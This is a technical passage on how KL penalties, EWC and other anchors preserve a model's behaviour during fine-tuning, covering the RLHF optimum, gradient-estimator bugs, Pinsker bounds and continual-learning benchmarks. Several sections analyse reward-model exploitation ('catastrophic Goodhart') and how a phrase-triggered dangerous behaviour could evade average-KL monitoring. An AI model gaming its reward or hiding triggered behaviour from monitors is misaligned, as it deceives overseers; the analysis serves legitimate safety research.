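new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 and the KL is 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the KL is 9, β falls by 1%. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. A nat is the unit of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten nats is a large divergence for a continuation of about 24 tokens, since a typical response is then roughly exp(10), or 22,000, times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

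The KL coefficient β can be too small or too large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports poor human ratings with β at 0 and at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, even though training also mixed in some of the original pretraining data. Some later methods reset the reference model during training or drop the KL term.

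Another variant, from *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), multiplies each token's log ratio by a measure of how certain the reference model was at that point, so the trained model can explore more freely where the reference model was unsure. This did better than the standard penalty on addition problems with small models. EWC does the reverse, giving the weakest protection to the behaviour that the old model was most confident about. The paper notes that this certainty weighting doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong.

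### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, one can solve the objective exactly. Leaving x out of the notation, training maximises

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

Q*(y) = P(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(Q*(y)/P(y)) + β · ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in J, the terms in P cancel and leave

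J(Q) = β · ln Z − β · Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / Q*(y) )

The first term does not depend on Q. The sum is the KL divergence between Q and Q*, which is lowest when the two are identical, so the best possible model is Q*.

Suppose the reference model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, A's unnormalized probability stays at 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 · e² = 0.739. B's new probability is 0.739 / (0.9 + 0.739) = 0.45.

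| β | Probability of B at the optimum | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the factor on B's odds from 7 to 22,000. The penalty is also bounded in this example. A model that always gave B would have a KL of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, so at β = 0.1 its penalty would be only 0.23 units of reward, while its reward would rise by 0.9.

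Under this formula, two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the reward model scores a formal and a casual version of an answer identically, the optimum preserves the reference model's balance between them. The objective therefore preserves habits that don't affect the reward, at least on the training prompts. But rewards often favour some habits over others. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with β at 0.1 and 0.03. Nobody had asked labellers to prefer copied text, but they rated it highly, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check and usually accurate. The models ended up copying whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

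The fine-tuned model also keeps some of the reference model's biases. Jaques and colleagues applied their method to a network that writes chemical formulas, with rewards for molecules that resemble drugs and are easy to synthesise. The trained network drifted towards simple molecules with a lot of carbon. They explain that simple formulas scored well on most of the rewards and that carbon was already highly likely under the reference model.

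Training may stop well short of the optimum, Q*. For the sentiment score, where the reward was known exactly, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of Q* by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the trained model's reward was still significantly below this estimate, but much longer training closed most of the gap.

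### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula for Q* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a measure of evidence and then rescaled. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and Q* as the posterior, which is the reference model updated to account for what people prefer.

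If the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and Q* is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the reference model generates a particular joke and a particular compliment equally often, and the joke has a 50% chance of being inoffensive while the compliment is certain to be, the joke's share of their combined probability falls from a half to a third. With β = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, so the joke's weight becomes 0.5¹⁰ and its share drops to about 0.1%.

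This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without a KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the objective does not reward variety. This collapse is therefore a separate problem from exploiting errors in the reward model. They also point to methods that approximate a similar target distribution by minimising forward KL, without reinforcement learning, and achieve comparable results. From this they infer that RLHF works because it brings the model close to the target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward.

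A Bayesian update is an attractive model for preserving dispositions because it changes beliefs only as far as the evidence requires. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways it can go wrong. The target distribution can poorly describe what people want, or training can approximate a good target badly. Either failure could cause a model to lose a disposition, but only the first depends on the reward and β.

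Their account, as they acknowledge, offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why the reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a result about where training converges is only suggestive of what happens in practice. It also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty, compared with stopping early at the same KL, raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. In those experiments, the penalty was little better than early stopping at keeping the model in the range where its reward was valid.

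### Fixed inputs and the model's own samples

Both anchors rely on the new task for their inputs, but they differ in what they do with those inputs.

| | LwF | KL-to-reference term |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor inputs | The new task's images, fixed in advance | Training prompts, plus the text the trained model has written so far |
| Outputs compared | Probabilities for all the old labels | Probabilities of the responses that the trained model samples |
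| When the reference model has to run | Once, before training | Throughout training |
| KL direction | Forward | Reverse |

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, whereas a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. As the language model changes, it writes different openings, and the KL penalty compares how the current and reference models would continue them. Sampling from the current model therefore applies the penalty to text that model is now likely to write. An LwF-style penalty on a fixed set of texts would compare the full next-token probabilities at every position, which gives more information per token, but it could miss problems that begin only after an opening the fixed texts don't contain.

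Reverse KL gives little protection to the reference model's rare behaviors, because it is estimated on samples from the trained model, and a response that the trained model has stopped giving never appears among them. Suppose a chatbot used to add a safety warning to 5% of its responses and now does so in only 0.01%. The reverse KL is 0.05 nats. The forward KL, as in LwF, is 0.26, so it protects the warnings more. At β = 0.03, the value for the Reddit summaries, the reverse KL penalty for losing the warnings is about 0.0015 units of reward, on a scale where rewards for the reference model's responses have a standard deviation of 1. A very slight preference for responses without warnings would outweigh it.

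### Errors in the gradient of the KL term

This account assumes that the code penalises reverse KL, but Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a common implementation of the penalty does not.

Since nobody can sum over all possible responses, training estimates the KL from samples drawn from the trained model. Three estimates are in wide use. With u standing for P(y)/Q(y), the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its current probability, they are

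- the log ratio, −ln u
- the variance-reduced estimate, −ln u + u − 1
- the squared estimate, ½ · (ln u)²

The log ratio and the variance-reduced estimate are both unbiased estimates of the reverse KL, and the second usually varies less from sample to sample. The squared estimate is biased, but its bias is small when the two models are similar.

Training requires the gradient of the KL, however, and differentiating a good estimate of the KL does not always give a good estimate of its gradient. A change in the weights affects the KL in two ways. It changes the value computed for each response, and it changes which responses the model samples. Adding one of these estimates to the loss and differentiating it automatically accounts only for the change in value.

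In the refusal example from the first section, the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time. Suppose training can adjust the log-odds of refusing, and the model currently refuses either 50% or 99.9% of the time. Training pushes the refusal rate up when the gradient is negative and down when it is positive.

| Estimate in the loss | Average gradient at 50% refusal | Average gradient at 99.9% refusal | Divergence it reduces |
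|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0 | 0 | None |
| Variance-reduced | −0.400 | 0.099 | Forward KL |
| Squared | −0.549 | 0.005 | Reverse KL |

Differentiating the log ratio gives random noise that averages to zero, so it doesn't anchor the model. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos found that the KL grew under this penalty, probably because the noise made the weights drift randomly. The variance-reduced estimate does pull the model back, but along the gradient of forward KL. The squared estimate is biased, but it is the only one of the three with the intended gradient.

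At 50% refusal, forward and reverse KL pull with similar force. At 99.9%, forward KL pulls about 21 times as hard towards the old rate of answering. The optimum changes as well. With forward KL as the penalty, it is

Q(y) = β · P(y) / (k − r(y))

where k is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with responses A and B, β = 0.1 now leaves A with a probability of 8.9%, compared with 0.04% under reverse KL. A developer who used the variance-reduced estimate in this way would, without knowing it, have chosen an anchor that preserves far more of the reference model's unrewarded behaviour.

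Tang and Munos say the open-source training libraries TRL and Open Instruct may be affected, as may the published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. They call the variance-reduced version a bug, and note that a paper written at the same time treats the same effect as a design choice. They also cite Ziegler and colleagues for putting the estimate in the loss, but that 2019 paper describes subtracting the log ratio from the reward. Subtracting it from the reward is sound because reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by the gradient of the response's log probability, which accounts for changes in which responses the model samples.

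Another error, found in many programs, is to compute a KL gradient for each token separately and add them up. This leaves out each token's effect on the rest of the response. Opening a reply with "Sure" may be only a small departure from the reference model but can lead to passages where the two models differ enormously. In the correct gradient, the term for each token includes the log ratios of all tokens from that one to the end of the response.

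How much these errors matter depends on how far the model moves. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics problems with β set to 0.001. The variance-reduced version and the correct one produced nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL. Tang and Munos suggest this happened because the model stayed so close to its reference that forward and reverse KL were almost equal. The differentiated log ratio produced the least reward for a given KL.

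They then had the same small model imitate one with 70 billion weights, starting from a large KL. The variance-reduced version made little progress, correct gradients for each token reduced the KL steadily, and correct gradients for the whole response reduced it faster. They did not test long reinforcement learning runs, but suspect that the choice could matter there too, since those runs let a model move far from its reference. For such runs, readers cannot tell from the phrase "a KL penalty" which divergence the training reduced, or whether it reduced any.

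## What the mathematics says: when the two penalties agree and when they differ

For very small changes in the weights, a penalty built on the full Fisher matrix is almost identical to a KL penalty on the same inputs. The two penalties differ when the changes are large, when EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, or when they use different inputs.

### Why the Fisher penalty approximates KL

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prove the link with a Taylor expansion. Let θ* be the old weights and d the change in them. For a given input, forward KL is the average, over outputs y drawn from the old model, of

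log p(y | θ*) − log p(y | θ* + d)

When d is small, the value, slope and curvature at the old weights are enough to approximate the second logarithm:

log p(y | θ* + d) ≈ log p(y | θ*) + dᵀg + ½ · dᵀC d

Here g is the gradient of the log probability and C is the matrix of its second derivatives. Subtracting cancels log p(y | θ*) and leaves the average of −dᵀg − ½ · dᵀC d. The average of g is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and any change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The average of −C is the Fisher matrix F. Therefore

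KL ≈ ½ · dᵀF d

Reverse KL has the same second-order approximation, because the two directions differ only at third order and above. This is consistent with Tang and Munos's result for a model that stayed close to its reference.

Averaging over a set of inputs gives the Fisher matrix for that set. Chaudhry and colleagues describe EWC as a penalty on the forward KL from the old model, simplified by keeping only the diagonal of this matrix. LwF also penalises forward KL, so if EWC kept the full matrix, then for small weight changes the two methods would differ mainly in the inputs they use.

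The same link holds for output anchors that penalise squared differences instead of KL. *Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models* (2021) expands such an anchor in the same way and gets a penalty on weight changes, which it likens to EWC's.

### Large changes

The chatbot that refuses a request 90% of the time shows how inaccurate the Fisher estimate can be for large changes. If training adjusts the log-odds of refusing, the Fisher value is 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09.

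| New refusal rate | Fisher estimate of KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.00051 | 0.00052 | 0.00054 |
| 50% | 0.217 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.367 | 0.100 |

For a change of one percentage point, the three figures agree to within about 6%. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 50%, the Fisher estimate is less than half the reverse KL, and if the rate rises to 99.9%, the estimate is ten times the reverse KL. The Fisher penalty depends only on the change in log-odds, which is about twice as large for the rise to 99.9% as for the fall to 50%.

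The error is larger when the starting model is confident. If the chatbot starts at 99% refusal and falls to 50%, the Fisher estimate is 0.10, while forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. An output anchor avoids this error because it compares the two models' actual outputs throughout training.

### Weights that compensate for each other

Replacing the full Fisher matrix with its diagonal causes errors even when the changes are tiny. Take a network with two weights,

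f(x) = a · relu(b · x)

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a and b both start at 1, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged for every x, so an output anchor charges nothing for this change.

We calculate the Fisher penalty by treating the output as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so the KL divergence is half the squared change in the output. At x = 1 and the starting weights, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each weight, so all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1. The full Fisher penalty, dᵀF d, is the square of the sum of the two weight changes, (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The diagonal version squares each change before adding, which gives 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, the same as the plain L2 anchor.

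| Change from (1, 1) | Actual squared change in output | Full Fisher | Diagonal Fisher | Plain L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To (2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| To (1.1, 0.909) | 0 | 0.00008 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| To (1.5, 1.5) | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full Fisher matrix gives a harmless change a penalty of 0.25 only because the change is large. In the second row, where the weights move about a tenth as far, this penalty is almost zero, while the diagonal penalty is still over 200 times as large. In the last row, both weights grow and their effects reinforce each other, so the diagonal penalty is too low rather than too high.

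Large networks have many such compensating changes, so *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko, 2017) rejects the size of the weights as a measure of the function.

The diagonal approximation worsens the trade-off between old and new learning. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified model of learning two tasks in sequence. With the full Fisher matrix, the network could retain the first task perfectly, provided it had many more inputs than underlying features and the tasks did not overlap too much. The penalty also preserved the first task's benefit to the second. These advantages were less robust with only the diagonal. Wang and colleagues describe a variant called R-EWC, which rotates the space of weights to make the Fisher matrix closer to diagonal, so that the approximation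 discards less.

### A gap in both penalties

Better approximations of the Fisher matrix do not help with inputs that nobody included. Suppose a chatbot's tendency to suggest seeking help depends on two features of a message:

score = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

Here x₁ is 1 for any request for advice, and x₂ is 1 if the user seems distressed and 0 otherwise. The reference weights are 1 and 2, so the score is 1 for an ordinary request and 3 for one from a user who seems distressed. No anchor input comes from such a user, so x₂ is 0 in all of them.

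Changing w₂ has no effect on the score for any anchor input, so an output anchor doesn't penalize it. The Fisher value of w₂ is also zero, because it is the average of x₂² over the same inputs. Suppose the new training data include distressed users and pull w₂ towards 0, with a loss of ½ · w₂². With either penalty, w₂ falls to 0, and the score for a distressed user drops from 3 to 1. A plain L2 anchor with λ = 1 penalizes changes to w₂ even without evidence that w₂ matters, so w₂ stops halfway, at 1, and the score drops only to 2.

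In this linear model, w₂ moves only if the new data contain distressed users. If they do, using the new data as anchor inputs, as LwF does, would close the gap. Deep networks are less predictable because the same weights help compute many features. Training on contracts can change how the model responds to distress, even if no contract mentions distress. Shared weights can also help, since matching a reference model on one set of inputs sometimes preserves behaviour on unrelated ones. We can't tell from the algebra alone which effect is larger.

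For dispositions, this weakens the argument that weight anchors restrain behaviour in situations nobody listed. A plain L2 anchor provides some of that restraint, but a full Fisher penalty has the same gap in coverage as an output anchor on the same inputs. Neither protects a disposition unless some anchor input elicits it or elicits other behaviour that uses the same weights.

The diagonal approximation can reduce this gap by accident. Suppose that the harmful requests among the anchor inputs are all in English, and that a model's refusal score is the sum of one weight for harmfulness and another for English. Raising the English weight by 1 and lowering the harmfulness weight by 1 leaves the score unchanged on those requests, so the output anchor and the full Fisher penalty are both zero on them. The diagonal Fisher penalty is 1² + 1² = 2, because it treats the two changes separately and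 misses that they cancel out. On a harmful request in another language, the changes don't cancel out, and the score falls by 1. The diagonal penalty therefore restrains a change that the full penalty would allow, but it also restrains harmless changes, such as the rescaling in the earlier example.

Measuring the difference over every possible input would avoid the problem but is impractical. Rannen Triki and colleagues prove that calculating the overall size of a ReLU network's function is NP-hard if the network has at least four layers, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Measuring the distance between two networks is at least as hard, because if one outputs zero everywhere, the distance is the size of the other's function. Rannen Triki and colleagues therefore estimate the size from a sample of inputs. Their guarantee weakens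 as the sample becomes less like the inputs the network will receive, and it becomes worthless if the sampling method can never produce some of those inputs.

### Combining weight and output anchors

Because coverage matters so much, several methods store a few inputs from the old task and anchor the model's outputs on those inputs. These methods keep the Bayesian reasoning behind EWC but place the prior over functions instead of weights.

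*Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) treats the last layer's weights as uncertain. This turns the network into a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. After each task, the method stores a small set of inputs and the distribution of the outputs at those inputs. During later tasks, a KL term penalises the network if its current features no longer fit the stored distribution.

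Storing outputs avoids a problem with storing last-layer weights, which can become obsolete as the layers beneath them change. In the two-weight network, a is the last layer and relu(b · x) is the feature it receives. If later training halves b, a stored value of 1 for a gives half the old output. A method that stored the old output can recover it by doubling a. Titsias and colleagues describe this problem for weight-based summaries in general.

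Their method stores inputs that are spread out and best allow it to reconstruct the rest. The choice matters most when few are stored. On ten tasks of scrambled handwritten digits, ten chosen inputs per task gave an average accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 48.2% for ten random ones. With 200 inputs per task, chosen and random inputs both gave about 94%. On a sequence of handwritten alphabets, the method reached 81.5% with two stored examples per character. For the same benchmark, Titsias and colleagues quote 67.3% for EWC and 62.1% for LwF from an earlier paper. An output anchor therefore did worse than EWC when it used the new task's inputs and much better when it used old ones. But EWC and LwF stored no old examples, so the comparison partly reflects the value of storing data.

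Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, argue that anchoring outputs ought to work better because a model's predictions matter and the exact values of its weights do not. They also admit that earlier output anchors had not consistently beaten weight anchors. Their method, FROMP, uses all the weights, and not just the last layer, to build a Gaussian process. It then adds the penalty

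½ · τ · (m − m*)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − m*)

where m and m* are the new and old predictions on the stored inputs, and τ sets the strength. The matrix K records how uncertain the old predictions were and how they vary together, so the penalty is weaker where the old model was unsure.

FROMP reached 94.9% accuracy on the scrambled digits with 200 stored inputs per task, while EWC reached 84%. A Bayesian weight anchor that also kept 200 random old examples reached 94.6%, so most of FROMP's lead over EWC on this benchmark may come from its access to old data. FROMP did better than the weight anchors on a harder sequence of small photographs. With ten stored images per task, its accuracy there was about 70% when the images were carefully chosen and about 45% when they were random.

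FROMP selects the images that the old model was least sure about, which usually lie near the boundary between two classes. This makes sense for preserving accuracy, since a small change to the model can make it misclassify these images. The rule could work poorly for preserving a disposition. With two possible outcomes, it ranks inputs by p(1 − p), the same quantity that makes EWC's protection of confident behaviour weak. The requests that the model refuses most reliably would therefore be among the last stored. A developer who wanted to protect those refusals would have to add such requests deliberately.

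Variational inference generalizes this approach by replacing an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023) applies it directly to functions, so training on each new task balances fitting the new data against staying near the distribution over functions learned so far. According to the paper, the methods of Titsias and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues have similar objectives.

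### Reconstructing the old training signal

An anchor could also be designed to reproduce the gradient that the old training data would supply if they were still available. *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (Khan and Swaroop, 2021) combines an output anchor with a weight anchor for this purpose. Its method, K-priors, replaces the old labels with the old model's predictions and adds a penalty on the distance from the old weights.

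In a generalised linear model, which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of features, this combination can be exact. Suppose the old training used L2 weight decay and reached its minimum, where the gradient of the old objective was zero. The output anchor replaces the loss on the old data, and the weight anchor replaces the old weight decay. If the K-prior uses all the old inputs, its gradient equals that of the old objective at every setting of the weights, so training on new data with it gives the same result as retraining on the old and new data together.

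If the method stores only some of the old inputs, its gradient has an error of

sum over the omitted inputs of φ(x) · (new prediction − old prediction)

where φ(x) stands for the features of input x. The error comes entirely from inputs that nobody stored, and it grows as the model's predictions on them change. In the distress example, if the old training data had included distressed users but the memory did not, this sum would be exactly the missing pull on w₂. The weight anchor would still restrain w₂, but only as strongly as the old weight decay did.

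For small changes, Khan and Swaroop approximate the error as a curvature matrix for the omitted inputs multiplied by the change in the weights. This product is the gradient of a Fisher penalty estimated on those inputs, so adding such a penalty would roughly cancel the error. An output anchor could then cover a few stored inputs accurately, with a Fisher penalty approximating the rest. This would require calculating the Fisher matrix while the old inputs were still available. The guarantee of exactness does not extend to deep networks.

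The stored inputs do not have to come from the old data, because the method uses the old model's predictions instead of correct labels. In principle, a few well-constructed inputs can reproduce the old gradient perfectly, although Khan and Swaroop say the optimal construction is difficult to achieve in practice. With 2–5% of the past data from a digit-recognition problem, their method came close to full retraining and did better than replaying the same stored examples with their original labels.

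### What a small KL guarantees

Even with good anchor inputs, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that every behaviour stays close to its old rate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that for any possible behaviour,

difference between the two models' probabilities ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of KL. If the KL is 0.0002 nats, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most one percentage point. At 0.08 nats, the limit is 20 points. At 2 nats or more, the limit reaches 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, well above that threshold.

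The limit is also in percentage points, which is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose that the reference model does something dangerous in one response in a million, and that further training raises this to one in a hundred. If nothing else about the responses changes, the reverse KL is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

A service that produces a million responses a day would go from about one dangerous response a day to 10,000. Reverse KL penalises the new behaviour about eight times as heavily as forward KL (0.082 nats compared with 0.010), but 0.082 nats is less than 2% of a 6-nat target.

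At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a small difference in reward is enough to cause such a shift. At β = 0.03 on Ziegler and colleagues' reward scale, the best policy produces the dangerous response 1% of the time if its reward is 0.28 standard deviations higher than that of the other responses. The KL term would correctly measure the increase, but the penalty would be too small to prevent it.

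Averaging over prompts also allows large changes on rare prompts. If one prompt in a thousand contains a certain phrase, a model could learn to produce the dangerous response whenever that phrase appears. The reverse KL on those prompts would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts would be only 0.014 nats. A developer who monitored only the average would hardly notice the change, but could detect it by measuring KL separately for different kinds of prompt.

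### Rewards with heavy tails

A small KL could still be enough if it limited how much a model could gain by exploiting errors in its reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how often the reference model's outputs receive extreme rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

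"Catastrophic Goodhart" defines the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on the reverse KL from the reference model, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit.

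The proof works by raising the probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. With c = 10, we can compare a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
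| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, choosing rarer and more extreme responses brings the KL close to zero while keeping the gain in reward. The KL stays near 10 nats with the light tail, because extreme responses are so improbable under the reference model.

If true value has a light tail, its average must approach the reference model's as the KL approaches zero. A policy can therefore earn a very high measured reward while being no more useful than the reference model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

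These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely grow together. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL or adjust β to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The failure cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit. Strictly speaking, any limit on response length also prevents it, because a finite set of responses has a highest reward, but that reward could still be high enough for the problem to matter in practice.

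Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and the other, Starling, with seven billion. Most of the reward distributions they sampled looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case was still consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, and they tested only these two models.

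Light-tailed errors in a reward model do not make the KL penalty sufficient, because the errors probably depend on a response's true value. Gao and colleagues found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true performance, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with very high errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

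## Experiments on image classifiers

Most direct comparisons between weight and output anchors use image classification, because the experiments take little compute and every answer is clearly right or wrong. Each kind of anchor has worked better in some of these comparisons, depending on how the experimenters test the network, how closely the new images resemble the old ones, and whether the network starts from pretrained weights.

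### Three ways to test the same network

Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Researchers call this sequence split MNIST, after the dataset that the digits come from. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, describe three ways to test the network at the end:

- In a task-incremental test, the network learns which pair a digit belongs to and only has to choose between the two. It usually has a separate set of outputs, called a head, for each pair.
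- In a domain-incremental test, nobody identifies the pair, but the network only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. All the pairs share one head with two outputs.
- In a class-incremental test, the network has to name the digit, choosing among all ten. It must therefore distinguish a 2 from a 9, although it never saw the two together in training.

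Fine-tuning a chatbot most resembles the domain-incremental case, because the vocabulary stays the same and prompts aren't labeled as belonging to the old task or the new one. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this case with learning to drive in different kinds of weather. Most research on image classifiers, however, tests the other two cases.

### Networks trained from scratch

Van de Ven and Tolias compared EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and LwF on split MNIST and on ten tasks of scrambled digits, like those in the original EWC experiments. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, in percent.

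| Anchor | Split digits, task | Split digits, domain | Split digits, class | Scrambled, task | Scrambled, domain | Scrambled, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

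On the split digits, LwF scored highest in all three tests, though every anchor did well in the easiest test and failed in the hardest. A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned gets a class-incremental score of 20%.

On the scrambled digits the order reversed. LwF did worse than both weight anchors in all three tests, and worse than no anchor at all in two of them. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that this is because random scrambling leaves the images of different tasks uncorrelated. The old network's responses to new images then carry little information about how it handled the old ones, as Li and Hoiem had feared when they tried LwF on images unlike those of the old task. An output anchor on unsuitable inputs can therefore hurt performance, because it still restrains the network's learning.

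The untuned strength of the LwF penalty may have contributed. Van de Ven and Tolias tuned λ for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, but set the weight of the LwF penalty by a formula based on the number of tasks so far. By the tenth task, the new labels counted for a tenth of the loss. An average over all tasks does not show whether a method forgot old scramblings or failed to learn new ones.

The search for λ also mattered for EWC. Van de Ven and Tolias got good task-incremental results from it where several other groups had not, and they credit a much wider search, which led them to values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They attribute the need for such large values to how easy it is to tell two digits apart, which makes the gradients, and therefore the Fisher values, very small by the end of each task. This is the same weakness EWC has with confident models, although a larger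 λ can compensate when all the Fisher values shrink together.

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, added simpler methods to the comparison. On split MNIST, a plain L2 anchor scored higher than EWC in the task-incremental (98.2% vs 97.7%), domain-incremental (66.0% vs 58.9%) and class-incremental (22.5% vs 19.8%) tests. Training without any anchor came close to EWC once they replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, with Adagrad. They suggest that Adagrad helps because it makes small updates to weights that past tasks used often.

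These results count against the earlier evidence that weighting by importance helps. They are not decisive, because EWC's score is very sensitive to λ. In the domain-incremental setting, Hsu and colleagues report a score for EWC five points lower than van de Ven and Tolias do, with almost the same network. But even the higher score does not beat plain L2. For LwF, Hsu and colleagues reused van de Ven and Tolias's results, so the two papers contain only one measurement of LwF's lead.

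Hsu and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping some old data. The memory that online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence need for their extra numbers could instead hold about 1,100 old images, and mixing these into training raised class-incremental accuracy to 90.8%.

Recent benchmarks on harder data still put LwF ahead of EWC for networks that start from random weights. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought 19 continual-learning methods into one software library and ran them under common conditions. In class-incremental tests with a single pass through the data, LwF scored 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, while EWC scored 10.0% and 5.3%. Such low scores are weak evidence about either anchor because, as Li and colleagues point out, one pass is too short for these networks to fit the data.

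Li and colleagues ran another experiment that bears more directly on the choice of anchor inputs, using five datasets that included photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When each dataset formed its own task, LwF finished at 39.8% and EWC at 26.2%. They then pooled all the classes and assigned them to tasks at random, so that a single task might contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7. LwF rose to 54.9%, while EWC hardly changed, at 28.7%, and most of the other methods got worse. Scores varied by about five points between runs, much less than LwF's gain of 15 points. LwF probably improved because mixing the datasets gave every new task some images that resembled the old ones, which made the new images better anchor inputs.

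A higher final score does not always mean less forgetting. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested 18 methods on radar signals instead of images, with 54 types of signal in ten tasks. They scored the networks by F1, which combines how many signals of each type a network finds with how often it is right when it names that type. These are the results after five passes through each task's data:

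| Anchor | Task-incremental F1 | Change on earlier tasks after learning them | Class-incremental F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | −60.9 | 0.9 |
| EWC | 59.3 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
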